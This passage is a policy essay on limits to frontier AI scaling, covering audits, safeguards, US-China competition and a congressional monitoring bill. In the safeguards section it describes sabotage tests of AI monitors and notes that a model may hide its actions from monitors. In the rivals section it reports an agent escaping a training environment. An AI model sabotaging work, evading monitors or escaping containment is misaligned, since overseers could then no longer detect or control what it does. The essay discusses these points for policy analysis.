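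Developers can set limits on particular abilities without a unit for measuring intelligence. They could agree not to train a stronger model once the current one can break into well-defended networks or carry out AI research alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure relates closely to the danger of recursive self-improvement, but companies would need to agree on what counts as a research task and how to determine who performed it.

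Relying on one measure is risky because the main source of progress can change. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many planned laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. Pretraining sped up again in 2026. A limit on pretraining alone would have missed most of OpenAI's earlier progress, and a limit on reinforcement learning alone would miss much of the recent acceleration. Loss has one advantage over a training compute threshold because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs.

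Nobody can predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Developers could therefore set limits close together and test thoroughly at each one.

### Whether outsiders can check

A limit among competitors works only if each believes that the others are keeping to it. Anthropic, a frontier company, gave the outside evaluator METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers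 move faster. Rivals would want to see the same kind of evidence before trusting a limit.

An auditor could check a limit without publishing such secrets. The auditor could write a new text after a model finishes pretraining, measure the model's loss per character on it, and announce only whether the model was within the limit. The model could not have memorised the text, and the developer could not have tailored the training data to it. Auditors could test the finished model's skills in a similar way.

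Hidden training runs are a bigger problem. To find them, auditors would need records of how a company uses its chips, and employees would need a safe way to report violations. Such checks are feasible in companies that already admit outside evaluators. They would be much harder to arrange between the United States and China, because each government would worry about letting foreign inspectors into datacentres that may also be used for military work.

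Open-weight models are a partial exception. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of its base model, anyone can measure the model's loss, but by then it is too late to stop the model from spreading.

### Whether safeguards can be judged adequate

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers may exceed a limit once they show adequate safeguards, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish that a very capable model is aligned. Pachocki concluded in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A company under commercial pressure might still call its safeguards adequate, and an auditor might have no agreed standard for challenging that claim.

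The proposal's defenders can reply that uncertainty is a reason to stay within the limit. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, it should not build the stronger model unless the safeguards can be shown to work. Showing this requires a specific test, such as one in which staff instruct a model to attempt sabotage in secret and count how often the monitors catch it. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a miss to show that the monitors fail less than once in 1,000 times.

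Even that would not settle the matter, because a model acting on its own may hide its actions better than one following orders. The developers' staff should therefore not make the final decision. In September, Pachocki suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards for continued development. An agreement based on the November proposal would have to name one of them.

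Pachocki considers defence against dangerous AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. A strict limit could delay tools that find and repair software flaws before criminals exploit them. Exempting defensive models would help little, because attackers could use the same capabilities.

### Whether rivals will join

Competition discourages any developer from slowing down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind. Constantin reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost".

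The leading US companies could probably agree on a limit first, because there are few of them and they already meet to develop standards under the White House accord. But Chinese developers are close behind, and the US lead could disappear within months if US companies stopped at a limit and Chinese ones continued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for pacing frontier development, but he has also warned about authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US" (quoted by Willison).

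Those months could still be used to improve monitoring and repair critical software. Chinese progress might also slow if the leading US models stopped improving. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on distillation, in which developers train their models on the output of someone else's, they would have less to copy. Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

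China's government also has its own reasons to want limits. It already requires approval before public chatbots launch, and its official safety guidance discusses loss of human control. But it has no reason to accept a limit that preserves an American lead. A deal would probably have to apply the same limit to both countries, which would let Chinese developers catch up by reaching it. In September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI, but international agreements usually take years.

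An agreement among US companies could lapse if an outside developer passed the limit. This would make joining less risky, but a single rival could end the agreement, and the companies might act on a false rumour. They should therefore require evidence from an independent body before any of them resumes training.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Congress could start by measuring how fast AI is taking over its own development, without deciding yet whether to limit it. In August 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response to "Pacing the Frontier". Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* lists three provisions:

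- CAISI, the US testing centre, would track how well AI systems research and develop later models on their own.
- Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review.
- Federal tests before release would have to cover a model's ability to do AI research on its own.

The second provision addresses the most important gap, because tests of a finished product may not detect a company's use of AI in its own research. The figures could show, for instance, that the share of research done without human review had doubled in three months. However, the provision applies only to developers that already work with federal evaluators, and it lets officials request figures but not demand them. Developers would also need to use the same definitions for officials to compare the results.

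The bill would give officials a record of normal progress, which they would need to tell whether a later limit was working. It should be easier to pass than a limit because it would not slow developers down. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.
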